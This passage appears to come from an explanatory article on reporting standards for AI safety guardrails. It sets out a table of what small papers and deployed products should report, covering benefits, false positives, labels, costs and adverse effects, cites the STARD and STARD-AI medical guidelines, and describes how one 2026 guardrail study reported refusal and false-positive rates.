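| Item | Small research paper | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|
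| Intervention | Model, version and number of settings tried | Also the products, users and dates covered |
| Benefit | Harmful answers with and without it, as counts | Also an estimate for real traffic |
| False positives | Counts on one ordinary and one hard set, with intervals | Also live traffic, by request and by session |
| Labels | A judge checked against people on about 100 answers | Two reviewers, who don't know which version they are judging |
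| Breakdown | Languages and topics tested | Rates by task, language and group |
| Flagged users | Not needed | Outcomes, notices, appeals and waiting times |
| Costs | Extra model runs per request and one test of ability | Computing, median and slowest delays, several tests of ability |
| Adverse effects | Harms that the authors did not look for | Harms sought, methods and results, including zeros |
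| Changes | Not needed | Both versions on the same prompts, and changes of policy |
| Who measured | Authors' ties to the developer | Also an outside check of a sample |

Medical researchers have already agreed on minimum sets of this kind. The STARD guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests require authors to cross-tabulate the test's results against the true diagnoses, which gives readers the confusion matrix. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the guidelines in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Authors don't always comply. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that listens to children's breathing, found that many studies gave too few figures to rebuild the matrix.

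*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows that a small paper can come close to reporting the short set. Its researchers used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, and defined each rate as a count over one of those totals. They warn that their main safety figure, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer, measures only whether the system refused, because nobody checked whether the answers were harmful. They also report how many prompts went to a second review, as a stand-in for delay and cost, which they did not measure. The results for every prompt are public, without personal details, so another team can compare a new guardrail with this one prompt by prompt and get a narrower margin of error than by comparing two separate percentages.
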